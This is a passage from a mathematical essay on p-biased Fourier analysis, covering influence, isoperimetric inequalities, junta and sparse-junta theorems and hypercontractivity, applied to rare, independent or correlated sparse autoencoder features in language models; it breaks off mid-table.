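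The formula is a simple case of an exact theorem by Last and Penrose (2009), in *Poisson process Fock space representation, chaos expansion and covariance inequalities*. A Poisson process scatters points at random, with independent numbers of points in separate regions. When very many features fire rarely and independently, the set of active features behaves almost like such a process. Last and Penrose proved that the variance of a function of a Poisson process is a sum over orders d. The order-d term is the square of the average difference from adding d given points, divided by d! and integrated over all choices of those points. The theorem doesn't require random signs or equal firing rates. With unequal rates, each set's squared average difference is multiplied by the product of its members' rates.

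Masking features changes the balance between single effects and interactions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* uses uniform masks over 16 active features per prompt. Each single effect then has a factor of 1/4, for a total of 4, and each of the 120 pairs has a factor of 1/16, for a total of 7.5. Pairs match single effects under these masks if interactions are on average about 73% as strong as single effects, compared with a seventh as strong on text. A model could therefore look mostly additive under such masks while interactions supply most of the variance on text. This comparison is rough because features that are active together on one prompt may interact more strongly than random pairs from the dictionary.

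### How pairs turn into single effects

Assuming random signs is convenient, but a model's interactions might mostly have the same sign. For example, if many features each make the same topic more likely, with diminishing returns, most of their pair coefficients would be negative.

Suppose that every single feature has on/off coefficient b_1 and every pair has b_2. Switching on one feature then changes f by b_1 plus b_2 for each other active feature. On average this is

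I_p({i}) ≈ b_1 + L b_2.

With L = 100, a feature's average effect includes 100 times the pair coefficient b_2. If b_1 is zero, the polynomial for f contains only pair terms, but the weight at degree 1 is still about L × (Lb_2)² = 1,000,000 b_2², compared with about L²b_2²/2 = 5,000 b_2² at degree 2. Single effects therefore appear to supply 99.5% of the variance.

The function in this example is b_2 times the number of active pairs, N(N−1)/2, where N is the number of active features. N is usually within about 20 of its average of 100. Over that range, N(N−1)/2 is close to linear in N, so the function is close to additive in the features.

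Even a slight imbalance of signs can put more weight at degree 1 than at degree 2. If every pair has a coefficient of +c_2 or −c_2 and 54% of them are positive, the average coefficient is 0.08c_2. This adds about 8c_2 to every feature's average effect and contributes about 6,400c_2² to the weight at degree 1, compared with about 5,000c_2² from the pairs themselves at degree 2.

Geneticists have measured something similar in the yellow monkeyflower. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* reports that interactions between genes raised the additive variance for most traits on average, but lowered it for particular combinations of allele frequencies.

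A large weight at degree 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model has no interactions. An additive approximation may predict the output very well on ordinary text, but it can fail when the number of active features changes. In the example with only pairs, a feature's average effect is 100b_2 at L = 100 and 50b_2 at L = 50, so masking half of the active features would halve the average effect of each remaining one.

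### Influence per token and effect per firing

The weight at each degree describes the whole function, while influence measures how much one feature matters. The influence of feature i is the variance in the output when that feature alone is redrawn at its own firing rate and the others stay fixed, averaged over the states of the other features. *A composition theorem for the Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture* (2013) defines influence this way, with a separate rate for each variable.

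With the other features fixed, the output takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1−p, so its variance is p(1−p) times the squared difference between them. Hence

Inf_i = p(1−p) E_p[(D_i f)²] = Σ_{S∋i} c_p(S)²,

where D_i f is the change in f from switching feature i on. The sum covers every set that contains i, including all of the feature's interactions.

The squared coefficient of the feature alone is p(1−p) times the square of the average change in the output when the feature turns on. Influence is p(1−p) times the average of the squared change, so positive and negative effects can't cancel. Under the uniform measure, a feature in an XOR raises the output half the time and lowers it half the time, so its coefficient is zero, but its influence is 1/4.

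For a 0/1 output, the squared difference is 1 when flipping the feature changes the output and 0 when it doesn't. The feature's influence is therefore p(1−p) times the probability that flipping it changes the output, so the influence is at most p(1−p), which is about 0.0001 in the running example.

That ceiling makes influence easy to misread. Suppose one feature fires on 0.01% of tokens and always decides the output when it does. Another, like the dense feature for the letter R, fires on 16% of tokens but decides the output only 1% of the times it fires. Their influences are about 0.0001 and 0.0013, so the common feature has about 13 times the influence even though it is a hundredth as likely to decide the output when it fires. Influence is a good measure of how much a feature contributes to the output over a large body of text. For finding a rare trigger, it is better to divide influence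 by p(1−p), which gives the chance that a flip matters.

### Different normalisations in the literature

Authors define influence with different factors in front, and the same symbol can stand for quantities that differ by thousands.

O'Donnell uses outputs of −1 and +1, whose variance is four times that of 0/1 outputs, so the influence of a feature is 4p(1−p) times the probability that flipping it changes the output. *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019) uses the same factor, with a separate p_i for each variable. In *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026), Filmus and Minzer redraw the variable and average the squared difference between the old and new outputs. The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so their factor is 2p(1−p).

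*Global hypercontractivity and its applications* (Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2021) omits the factor 4p(1−p) and defines influence as the probability that flipping an input changes the function's value. This matches O'Donnell's definition at p = 1/2, where the factor equals 1, but at p = 0.0001 it gives a value about 2,500 times larger. Readers need to check which definition a theorem uses before applying its "small influence" assumption.

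The total influence is the sum over all features. A set of size |S| appears once for each of its members, so

total influence = Σ_S |S| c_p(S)².

Dividing the total influence by the variance gives the average degree, which is the average set size weighted by each set's share of the variance. Every non-empty set has at least one member, so the average degree is at least 1 and the total influence is at least the variance. This is the Poincaré inequality, and it is an equality when the function is additive.

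### Raising every firing rate at once

Total influence also predicts how the output would respond if all features became slightly more common. The Margulis–Russo formula says that, for any function f,

d E_p[f] / dp = Σ_i E_p[D_i f].

The proof gives each feature its own rate p_i. The average of f is then p_i times its average with feature i on, plus 1−p_i times its average with feature i off. This is linear in p_i, and the slope is the average effect of switching feature i on. When all the rates rise together, the average of f has a slope equal to the sum of these individual slopes.

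The formula is easier to interpret when f is a monotone 0/1 function, meaning that switching a feature on never turns the output off. D_i f is then either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability that flipping feature i changes the output. The slope equals the total influence as Keevash and colleagues define it, which is the total influence as defined here divided by p(1−p).

*Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) proves the formula by differentiating the probability of each on/off pattern, p^N (1−p)^{n−N}, where N is the number of active features. An intermediate step shows that the slope also equals the covariance between f and N, divided by p(1−p). If features fired independently, one could therefore estimate the effect of raising every firing rate by checking whether the output is higher on tokens with more active features, without switching any feature on or off.

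For example, when n is large and p = (ln 2)/n, the OR of all n features is on for about half of all tokens, because the chance that every feature is off is (1−p)^n ≈ e^{−ln 2} = 1/2. Flipping a feature changes the output only when all the others are off, which also has a probability of about 1/2. The slope is therefore about n/2.

For a million features the slope is 500,000, but p is only about 0.0000007, so raising every firing rate by 10% raises the chance that the output is on from 50% to about 53%. The total influence is p(1−p) × n/2, or about 0.35, and stays there however large n is.

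| Definition | Influence of one feature | Total influence of the OR |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a 0/1 output (used here) | p(1−p) × chance that a flip matters | (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 |
| Filmus and Minzer | 2p(1−p) × the same chance | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| O’Donnell | 4p(1−p) × the same chance | 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 |
| Keevash and colleagues | the chance itself | n/2 |

The OR has a low average degree, about 1.39. Degree d supplies a share (ln 2)^d/d! of the variance, which is 69% for degree 1, 24% for degree 2, and 6% for degree 3. But the function depends equally on all n features, each with an influence of about 0.35/n. Under the uniform measure, a 0/1 function with small total influence must be close to one that depends on only a few features. This junta theorem fails for small p, and the OR is the standard example.

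The small total influence also means that the output responds gradually to the firing rate. For the output to go from being on for 10% of tokens to being on for 90%, L has to rise from about 0.11 to 2.3, a factor of 22. O'Donnell calls this a coarse threshold. A sharp threshold, where a small relative change in p takes the output from almost always off to almost always on, requires a large total influence.

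### How small the total influence can be

A 0/1 output that is on for a fraction μ of tokens can't have an arbitrarily small total influence. The p-biased edge-isoperimetric inequality sets the minimum. If we write J for the total influence without the factor p(1−p), then for any 0/1 function that is not constantly zero and any p up to 1/2,

p J ≥ μ log_p μ.

For monotone functions, the isoperimetric inequality holds at every p. In geometry, an isoperimetric inequality limits how small the boundary of a set of a given size can be. For example, a circle has the shortest boundary for its area. Here, the 2^n on/off patterns are the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two patterns that differ in one feature. The set contains the corners where the function outputs 1, and J measures its boundary, the edges that join a corner in the set to one outside it.

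AND has the smallest boundary here. An AND of k features is on with probability μ = p^k, so log_p μ = k. Flipping one of its features changes the output only when the other k−1 are on, so J = kp^{k−1}. Then pJ = kp^k = μ log_p μ, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. According to Keevash and colleagues, equality holds only for ANDs.

An active feature is decisive if switching it off would turn the output off. For a monotone function, pJ is the average number of decisive features per token, since each feature is on with probability p independently of the others. Dividing by μ gives the average over tokens where the output is on, and by the inequality this average is at least log_p μ. If features fire at a rate of 0.001 and the output is on for one token in a million, the tokens where the output is on have at least two decisive features on average.

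Ellis, Keller and Lifshitz (2017), in *On a biased edge isoperimetric inequality for the discrete cube*, give a short proof by adding one feature at a time. Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the chances that the output is 1 when feature i is on and when it is off, and let J⁺ and J⁻ be the corresponding totals over the other features. Then

μ = pμ⁺ + (1−p)μ⁻ and J = J_i + pJ⁺ + (1−p)J⁻,

where J_i is the chance that flipping feature i matters. This chance is at least the difference between μ⁺ and μ⁻. Assuming the inequality for functions of n−1 features gives lower bounds for J⁺ and J⁻, and some calculus shows that the pieces add up to at least μ log_p μ. When μ⁻ is zero, so that the output needs feature i, nothing is lost in this step. An AND has that property for each of its features in turn.

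The inequality also limits how additive a rare output can be. Multiplying both sides by 1−p and dividing by the variance μ(1−μ) gives

average degree ≥ (1−p) log_p μ / (1−μ),

which is close to log_p μ when p and μ are small. An output that is on about as often as its input features can therefore be almost additive, as a copy of a single feature is. One that fires only once in a million tokens, when its inputs fire once in a thousand, must have an average degree of about 2 or more. A 0/1 output much rarer than its inputs has to involve interactions, and an AND has the lowest average degree possible at its firing rate.

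A function that nearly reaches the minimum must also be close to an AND. Ellis and colleagues proved that if pJ exceeds μ log_p μ by at most εμ, for a small enough ε, then f is close to a function that only requires certain features to be on or off. The two disagree, as a fraction of μ, by at most a constant times ε′/ln(1/ε′), where ε′ = ε ln(1/p). The condition is stricter for rare features because ln(1/p) rises from 0.7 at p = 1/2 to 9.2 at p = 0.0001, so an output has to be about 13 times closer to the minimum for the same guarantee.

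When the OR of a million features is on, an average of 0.69 active features are decisive, about 14 times the inequality's minimum of 0.05. This ratio is ln(1/p), which grows without limit as the features become rarer.

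## Which theorems about simple functions survive when p is small

Under the uniform measure, a function with a 0/1 output is close to a junta, meaning a function of only a few of its inputs, if it has low total influence or nearly all its weight at low degree. For a dictionary of features, this would be very convenient because a junta of ten features has at most 2^10 = 1,024 non-zero coefficients, however large the dictionary is, so one could list every interaction. When features are rare, most theorems of this type fail or hold only with enormous constants. The theorems that replace them still limit how many features each interaction involves, but they allow a great many interactions.

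### What the uniform theory promises

Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved that a 0/1 function of degree d depends on at most d·2^(d−1) inputs, which is 4 for degree 2 and 12 for degree 3. A function's degree is the same for every p, so the theorem holds unchanged for rare features. It is hard to use, though, because the exact degree can depend on coefficients too small to measure.

A more useful theorem has to allow small errors. A function f is ε-close to g when the average of (f − g)² is at most ε. If both functions have 0/1 outputs, this average is the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. Dropping all terms above degree d from f gives the closest function of degree at most d, so f is ε-close to such a function exactly when its weight above degree d is at most ε.

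*Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube* (Dinur, Filmus and Harsha, 2024) starts from two theorems of this kind for p = 1/2. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that if a 0/1 function is ε-close to degree 1, then it is O(ε)-close to a function of at most one input, where O(ε) means at most a constant times ε. Kindler and Safra extended this to degree d, where the nearby function is a 0/1 function of degree d and is therefore a junta by Nisan and Szegedy's theorem.

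By Friedgut's junta theorem, a 0/1 function with total influence I is ε-close to a function that depends on at most 2^{O(I/ε)} inputs. This bound can be huge. For I = 2 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 20 times a constant. But the bound does not grow with the total number of inputs, so if the dictionary is large enough, the approximating function depends on only a small fraction of the features.

### Hypercontractivity and where p enters

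Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2017), in *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas*, trace the trouble at small p to hypercontractivity, the inequality behind earlier proofs of such theorems. It compares two measures of a function's typical size,

‖f‖_2 = (E[f²])^{1/2} and ‖f‖_4 = (E[f⁴])^{1/4}.

The fourth power gives more weight to rare, large values, so ‖f‖_4 is at least as large as ‖f‖_2, and their ratio measures how spiky the function is. Under the uniform measure, a function of degree at most k satisfies

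‖f‖_4 ≤ (√3)^k ‖f‖_2.

A limit on spikiness also limits the number of inputs that a low-degree 0/1 function can depend on. Suppose that g takes only the values −1, 0 and 1 and is non-zero with probability δ. Then E[g²] and E[g⁴] both equal δ, so the ratio of the 4-norm to the 2-norm is δ^{−1/4}. If g has degree k, this ratio is at most (√3)^k, so δ is at least 9^{−k}. For a 0/1 function f, the difference D_i f from switching feature i on takes only the values −1, 0 and 1. If f has low degree, every input that ever matters must therefore matter fairly often, and the total influence limits how many of these inputs there can be.

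For smaller p, O’Donnell proves the bound

‖f‖_4 ≤ (√3 p^{−1/4})^k ‖f‖_2.

At p = 0.0001, p^{−1/4} is 10, so the limit on the ratio grows by a factor of about 17 per degree, compared with 1.7 at p = 1/2. For a function of degree 3, the limit is about 5,200 instead of 5.2. The lower bound on δ falls from 9^{−k} to (p/9)^k, so an input that matters can matter extremely rarely.

A better proof could not remove the dependence on p. The basis function φ_i has E[φ_i²] = 1 and E[φ_i⁴] ≈ 1/p, so the ratio of its 4-norm to its 2-norm is about 10 at p = 0.0001. For a product of k distinct basis functions, the ratio is about 10^k. Each φ_i is large only when its feature is active, and the product is largest when all k features are active at once, which is even rarer.

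If features have different firing rates, the rarest one sets the bound. Adding a single feature that fires on one token in ten million raises the factor from 17 to about 97 per degree. If every feature in the dictionary fired on at least 16% of tokens, the factor would be 2.7. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) says that uniform results typically extend to other values of p as long as p stays away from 0 and 1. For example, it proves that if an output is on when some polynomial of degree k exceeds a threshold, all but ε of the output's weight lies at or below a degree that depends on k, ε and how close p may come to 0 or 1.

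### Friedgut's theorem with rare features

Friedgut's proof turns the factor per degree into a bound on the size of the junta. For a function with outputs of −1 and +1, as in O'Donnell, and total influence I, we first drop every term above degree k = I/ε. Since I is the sum of |S| c_p(S)², the dropped terms have a total weight of at most ε.

We then drop every term that contains a feature of very low influence. Hypercontractivity gives, for each feature i,

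Σ_{S∋i} (√p/3)^{|S|} c_p(S)² ≤ Inf_i^{3/2}.

The terms of size up to k that contain feature i therefore have total weight at most (3/√p)^k Inf_i^{3/2}. Summing over all features with influence below a cutoff τ gives at most (3/√p)^k √τ I, which equals ε when τ = (ε/I)² (p/9)^k. At most I/τ features have influence above τ, and the function depends only on those, up to a small error.

With this cutoff, I/τ is (I³/ε²)(9/p)^k, so the junta has (1/p)^{O(I/ε)} features. At p = 0.0001, an exponent of 1.5 would already make this a million, the size of the whole dictionary. The OR that is on for half of all tokens has total influence I = 1.39, so for the same p and ε = 0.1, the bound is above 10^70.

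Kindler and Safra's theorem has the same problem. According to Dinur and colleagues, the general version of the theorem shows that f is close to a junta of O(1/p^{4d}) features, where d is the degree, with an error of O(ε + ε^{5/4}/p^{4d}). For degree 1 and p = 0.0001, that is a constant times 10^16 features, and the second error term is smaller than the first only when ε is below 10^−64.

The OR of about 1/p features has low total influence but depends equally on all of them, so the problem is not just that these bounds are weak. O'Donnell notes that when such an OR is on half the time, it differs from any function of a vanishing fraction of its features on more than a tenth of inputs. In another of his examples, the features have a fixed circular order and the function is on when any three neighbouring features are all on. At the firing rate where this function is on half the time, its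 total influence is at most 12, and no small junta approximates it well.

### Many small triggers

Both examples are still simple in a weaker sense, because each is an OR of small ANDs. An OR of ANDs is called a DNF (disjunctive normal form), and its width is the number of features in its largest AND. An OR of single features has width 1, and the example with neighbouring features has width 3. Each AND acts as a trigger that is enough on its own to turn the output on.

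In 1999, Friedgut conjectured that any function with total influence at most K is ε-close to a DNF whose width depends only on K and ε, provided that switching features on never turns the output off. He proved this for properties of random graphs and some related functions with enough symmetry.

The general conjecture remained open until 2026. *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* (2026) proves it for every p between 0 and 1, with an explicit bound on the width when p is small. Filmus and Minzer also discuss the proof. For rare features, the theorem is the closest substitute for Friedgut's junta theorem, but it limits only the size of each trigger, not the number of triggers. It also requires the output to be monotone, and O'Donnell points out that the conjecture is false without this assumption. The assumption may not hold in language models, where features often suppress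 outputs as well as promote them.

Jean Bourgain found a weaker substitute that does not need monotonicity, in which the features that matter can change from one input to the next. Let k = I/ε again. For each input y, there is a set of at most exp(O(k)) notable features. On average over inputs, all but 2ε of the sum of the squared Fourier terms, c_p(S)² φ_S(y)², comes from sets S of at most k notable features. None of the constants depends on p.

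In the OR example, no feature is notable until we see the input, and then the notable features are the few that are on. A function can therefore look like a junta on every token and still depend on the whole dictionary. Hamed Hatami later made this idea precise by proving that every 0/1 function with low total influence is close to a "pseudo-junta". O'Donnell objects that whether a function is a pseudo-junta depends on the probability distribution, so we cannot recognise one from its formula alone.

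### Functions that no small set of features controls

Another approach is to restrict hypercontractivity to a smaller class of functions. Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *Hypercontractivity for Global Functions and Sharp Thresholds*, observed that the functions that violate the uniform inequality are all local, meaning that a few features can change the output a great deal. For functions that are not local, which they call global, they proved a version of the inequality with constants that do not depend on p.

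To measure how much a set S of features can change the output, they use its generalised influence,

G(S) = E_p[(D_S f)²],

where D_S f is the alternating difference from switching the features in S on and off. The rescaled coefficient I_p(S) is the average of the same difference without the square, so positive and negative interactions can cancel in I_p(S) but not in G(S). For a single feature, G is its influence divided by p(1−p), which is the effect per firing.

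Their inequality also involves noise. The noise operator T_ρ keeps each feature's state with probability ρ, otherwise redraws it as active with probability p, and averages f over the result. This multiplies the Fourier coefficient of S by ρ^{|S|}, so high-degree coefficients shrink the most. At p = 1/2, ‖T_ρ f‖_4 ≤ ‖f‖_2 holds for every function f if ρ is at most 1/√3, or about 0.58. For a function that copies one rare feature, the same bound requires ρ to be below about p^{1/4}, which is 0.1 at p = 0.0001. Noise that strong divides the coefficient of a pair by 100, which leaves too little of the function for most purposes.

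For global functions, a fixed amount of noise is enough. If G(S) ≤ β E_p[f²] for every set S, then

‖T_{1/5} f‖_4 ≤ β^{1/4} ‖f‖_2.

The smallest possible β is 1, because G(∅) = E_p[f²]. Applying the theorem to a function of degree k and undoing the noise gives ‖f‖_4 ≤ 5^k β^{1/4} ‖f‖_2. The factor per degree is now 5 at every p, whereas before it was 17 at p = 0.0001 and larger for rarer features. *The optimal hypercontractive constants for ℤ₃ and biased Bernoulli random variables* (2026) reports that Keller, Lifshitz and Marcus have since proved a sharp version.

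Three functions in the running example show what β measures:

| Function | Largest G for a single feature, divided by E[f²] | Largest G for a pair, divided by E[f²] | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of one feature | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Number of active features minus its mean | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| y_1y_2 + y_3y_4 + … over the whole dictionary | 0.02 | 200 | 200 |

For the copy, β^{1/4} is 10, so the theorem gives the old factor of p^{−1/4}. The number of active features is as global as a function can be, because no single feature changes it by much. The third function shows why we need to consider sets of features. Each feature in it has a small effect on average, but switching on the right pair changes the output by 14 times its typical size. Under the uniform measure, small influences for single features make all the generalised influences small, so there is no need to check pairs separately.

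### Small sets that raise the chance of an output

Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that, under the uniform measure, a 0/1 function with total influence K and an average not too close to 0 or 1 has some input with influence at least e^{−O(K)}. This theorem fails too when p is small, because every influence is tiny in the OR of many rare features. Keevash and colleagues use their inequality to prove a version in which a small set of features replaces the single input.

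As before, let J be the total influence without the factor p(1−p), and let μ be the fraction of tokens on which the output is on. If the function is monotone, μ is not too close to 0 or 1, and pJ is at most K, then switching on some set of O(K) features raises the chance that the output is on by at least e^{−O(K)}. Bourgain had earlier proved this with the weaker bound e^{−O(K²)}. An example by Ben-Or and Linial shows that the new bound is the best possible up to the constant in the exponent.

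A second theorem covers outputs that are almost never on. If pJ < Kμ for some K ≥ 1, then there is a set of at most CK features such that, when all of them are on, the output is on with probability at least e^{−CK}. C is a fixed constant, so for a given K these bounds don't depend on p or μ.

For a monotone output, pJ/μ is the average number of decisive features on the tokens where the output is on. An AND of three rare features always has three decisive features when it is on, so K can be any number above 3. At p = 0.0001, the output is on for one token in 10^12, and switching on those three features raises that rate to 1. The theorem guarantees a smaller increase. If C were 5, for instance, the guaranteed rate would be about e^{−15}, or 3 × 10^−7, which is still 300,000 times the original rate.

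The theorem is interesting for rare behaviours because it applies to functions far more complicated than an AND. An output might have millions of triggers that overlap in complicated ways, but if it has only a few decisive features on average when it is on, some small set of features must still raise the chance that it is on enormously. The theorem does not identify that set. Equivalently, if no small set raises the chance by much, the output must have many decisive features on average when it is on.

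Rare outputs are sensitive to noise at p = 1/2, but some are not at small p. Suppose an output is on for a fraction μ of inputs, and we redraw each feature with probability 2/3. At p = 1/2, hypercontractivity implies that if the output was on, it stays on with probability at most √μ, which is 1% for an output that is on once in 10,000 inputs. But an output that copies a feature which fires once in 10,000 tokens stays on about a third of the time, because the feature is left unchanged with probability at least 1/3. Keevash and colleagues proved that rare outputs are sensitive to noise at small p too, if they are global.

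### Sparse juntas

The results so far assume low total influence. Dinur and colleagues make the stronger assumption that nearly all the weight lies at low degree, which lets them describe the function almost completely.

The analysis uses the on/off polynomial, f = Σ_S m(S) y_S, because its coefficients do not change with p and it can have far fewer terms than the Fourier expansion.

Let f be a 0/1 function that is ε-close to degree d under the p-biased measure, with p at most 1/2. The main theorem of Dinur and colleagues gives a polynomial g of degree d such that rounding g to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a function O(ε)-close to f. This polynomial has three properties, with a constant C that depends only on d:

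1. Whenever at most d features are on, g is exactly 0 or 1.
2. For every set T and every number e, at most C/p^e sets that contain T and have e extra features have non-zero on/off coefficients.
3. For every e, at most Cε/p^e patterns with e active features are minimal patterns on which g is neither 0 nor 1. A pattern is minimal if switching off any of its active features, in any combination, brings g back to 0 or 1.

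The converse also holds. If g has these properties, rounding it gives a function that is O(ε)-close to degree d. The properties therefore characterize such functions up to constants.

The first property restricts the coefficients to a fixed finite set. Each m(S) is an alternating sum of the values of g on the subsets of S, and those values are all 0 or 1, so m(S) is a whole number between −2^{|S|−1} and 2^{|S|−1} for every non-empty set S. For pairs, it can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2.

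The second property makes g a sparse junta. In the 2017 version, Dinur and colleagues call it a branching factor of O(1/p). For any set of features, the number of possible larger terms containing that set grows by a factor of at most about 1/p with each extra feature. Each extra feature is active with probability p, so the two factors cancel, and the average number of active terms stays below a constant.

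In the running example, with the constant C set to 1, the limits are as follows:

| Size of term | Sets in the dictionary | Most that can have a non-zero coefficient | Share of all sets | Active terms per token at this limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | 10^4 | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^11 | 10^8 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 10^12 | 0.0006% | 1 |

A sparse junta can therefore contain 100 million pair terms, but only about one of them is active on a typical token. If every pair in the dictionary had a term, about 5,000 would be active. Each feature can also appear in at most about 10,000 pair terms, and about one of those is active when the feature is on.

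When features are rare, a 0/1 output of nearly low degree simplifies on each token separately. We need only a few terms, each with a small whole-number coefficient, to explain one token, but we may need 100 million such terms to describe the function on all tokens.

The third property tightens these limits when ε is small. At degree 1, suppose g is the sum of M single features. Then g is 0 or 1 unless two or more features are on together, so the minimal bad patterns are the M(M−1)/2 pairs. The number of pairs must stay below Cε/p², so M can be at most about √ε/p, up to a constant. With ε = 0.0001, that is about 100 features, and the output is an OR that is on for about 1% of tokens. Filmus proved the degree-1 case in an earlier theorem.

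At degree 2, a polynomial can take values other than 0 and 1 in more ways. The sum y_1y_2 + y_3y_4 is 2 when all four features are on, and y_1(y_2 + y_3) is 2 when all three are on. Dinur and colleagues list 14 bad patterns of this kind for functions that are 0 when every feature is off. Each may occur in g, as long as the bad patterns together affect only an O(ε) fraction of tokens.

If the function is monotone, the nearby function is an OR of ANDs, each with at most d features, and the same limit of C/p^e applies to the number of ANDs.

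### Gluing together uniform answers

The proof avoids hypercontractivity at small p by turning the problem into many problems with p = 1/2. To draw an input from the p-biased measure, we can choose a random set S that includes each feature independently with probability 2p, turn off every feature outside S, and toss a fair coin to decide whether each feature inside S is on. Each feature is then on with probability p, independently of the others. In the running example, S contains about 200 features, and about 100 of them are on.

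Once we fix S, the function depends on about 200 features under the uniform measure. On average over S, it is still ε-close to degree d. Kindler and Safra's theorem therefore gives a 0/1 junta g_S that approximates f on that small cube.

The next step is to check that these local answers are consistent. Suppose two sets S_1 and S_2 share about 141 of their 200 features. On the shared features, both g_{S_1} and g_{S_2} approximate the same function f. Two different juntas of bounded size must disagree on a sizeable fraction of inputs, so if both are close to f, they are usually identical on the shared features.

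Dinur and colleagues choose the coefficients of g by majority vote. For each set A of at most d features, m(A) is the most common value among the local answers for the sets S that contain A. They prove that the resulting polynomial matches g_S for all but an O(ε) fraction of the choices of S.

The vote also explains the branching factor. If m(A) is non-zero, then A has a non-zero coefficient in at least half of the local answers for sets that contain A. A random S contains A with probability (2p)^{|A|}, so A adds at least (2p)^{|A|}/2 to the average number of non-zero coefficients in a local answer. Each local answer has at most a fixed number K of non-zero coefficients, so at most 2K/(2p)^e sets A of size e can have non-zero m(A). For pairs at p = 0.0001, this bound is 50 million times K.

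Since g is a polynomial, it could still take very large values on the rare inputs where it differs from f. Dinur and colleagues rule this out using what they call the reverse union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, and it can be far less if the events tend to happen together. The terms in a sparse junta overlap so little that the chance that some term is active is at least a constant times the sum. Many terms are therefore rarely active at once, and the average squared error is also O(ε). Finally, they adjust a small number of coefficients to give g the first property.

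### Why such outputs are nearly constant

A surprising corollary is that a 0/1 function that is ε-close to degree d is nearly constant when ε and p are small. It is within O(ε^{1/m} + p) of a constant, where m depends only on d and equals 2 for degree 1 and 4 for degree 2.

The exponent comes from a question about ordinary polynomials in one variable. Suppose that g depends only on N, the number of active features in some group, so that g = P(N) for a polynomial P of degree d. Then m is the largest number for which P can be 0 or 1 at each of N = 0, 1, …, m − 1 while P(0) and P(1) differ. For degree 2, the best choice is

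P(N) = N(3 − N)/2,

which has the values 0, 1, 1 and 0 for N from 0 to 3, and −2 for N = 4.

In on/off form, this function has a coefficient of 1 for each feature in the group and −1 for each pair, so it is the OR with all terms above pairs removed. If the group has 1,000 features at p = 0.0001, an average of 0.1 features are on per token, and four or more are on for about four tokens in a million. The output is on for about 9.5% of tokens. All 499,500 pairs in the group have non-zero coefficients.

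With independent rare features, a 0/1 output that is on for half of all tokens therefore can't be very close to a low-degree function. For each d, at least a fixed amount of its weight must lie above degree d, however small p is. That amount may be small, since the OR that is on half the time has only about 1.1% of its variance above degree 3. The restriction doesn't hold at p = 1/2, where a copy of a single input is on half the time and has degree 1.

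The bound on the number of terms also shrinks as ε does. For a function of degree 2 that is 0 when every feature is off, Dinur and colleagues show that at most O(1 + ε^{1/4}/p²) pair terms contain no smaller non-zero term. With p = ε = 0.0001, this is about 10 million, up to a constant, compared with 100 million from the branching factor alone.

### Outputs of 0 and 1, and independent inputs

All the theorems that describe a function's structure require 0/1 outputs. A logit is a real number, and it can be the sum of a million single-feature effects of different sizes. Such a logit has degree 1 and no interactions, but it depends on every feature in the dictionary and is neither a junta nor a sparse junta. The hypercontractive inequalities hold for real-valued functions, but they limit how spiky a logit can be, not how many terms it has.

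Dinur and colleagues extend their theorem to outputs with any fixed, finite set of values. The extended theorem could apply to a later feature's strength, rounded to a few levels. The constants depend on the set of values, so finer rounding weakens the result.

One can also turn a logit into a 0/1 output by thresholding it, but this changes the interactions. The sum y_1 + y_2 is additive, but thresholding it at 1.5 gives an AND, whose variance comes almost entirely from the interaction between y_1 and y_2 when p is small. We may therefore learn little about the interactions in the logit from a list of interactions for the thresholded output.

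Low total influence is not enough for the sparse junta theorem either. It implies that f is ε-close to degree I/ε, but the constant hidden in the theorem's O(ε) error bound depends on the degree. As ε shrinks, the degree rises and the constant changes, so the guaranteed error need not get smaller.

The theorems also assume that features fire independently, and the sparse junta theorem assumes that they all fire at the same rate. Real features violate both assumptions. Dinur and colleagues proved a version of their theorem in the 2017 paper for one kind of dependence, in which the same number of features is on for every input. Keevash and colleagues report that later authors derived hypercontractive inequalities for this setting and others by reducing them to the p-biased case.

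## Features that fire together, in fixed numbers or at different strengths

The analysis so far assumes that features are independent and either on or off. But many features fire together because they respond to the same text. Some autoencoders also force a fixed number of features to be on, and a feature that is on can be weak or strong. Correlation matters most, because it changes Fourier quantities by a factor of 1,000 or more for some pairs of features.

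### How often real features fire together

In a 2024 project, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of features fired on the same token and compared the counts with p_i p_j, the rate for independent features. They used dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features for GPT-2 Small and Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The observed rates were more spread out than they would be if the features were independent. Many pairs fired together much less often than expected. Some fired together more often than expected, but this was less common in wider dictionaries.

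They also looked for clusters by linking pairs of features with a high Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Most features ended up in no cluster. But they had set the cut-off for a link so that no cluster had more than 200 features, and a stricter cut-off always leaves more features alone, so the isolated features are only weak evidence of independence.

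Sample size is a problem too. About 30 features were active per token in the wider GPT-2 dictionaries, which gives an average firing rate of 0.06% in the widest. Two independent features at that rate would fire together about 0.8 times in a sample of two million tokens, which is roughly the size of one that Clarke and colleagues report. At p = 0.0001 the expected number is 0.02. A rare pair could easily have a count of zero even if the features were independent, so a zero can't show that they fire together less often than chance.

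The choice of measure also matters. The table compares four hypothetical pairs. The third contains a feature that fires on 16% of tokens, like the dense letter feature that Sun and colleagues describe.

| Pair | Tokens with both on | Ratio to chance | Jaccard similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent features, p = 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| Two features, p = 0.0001, that often fire together | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
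| Independent features, p = 0.0001 and p = 0.16 | 1 in 62,500 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |
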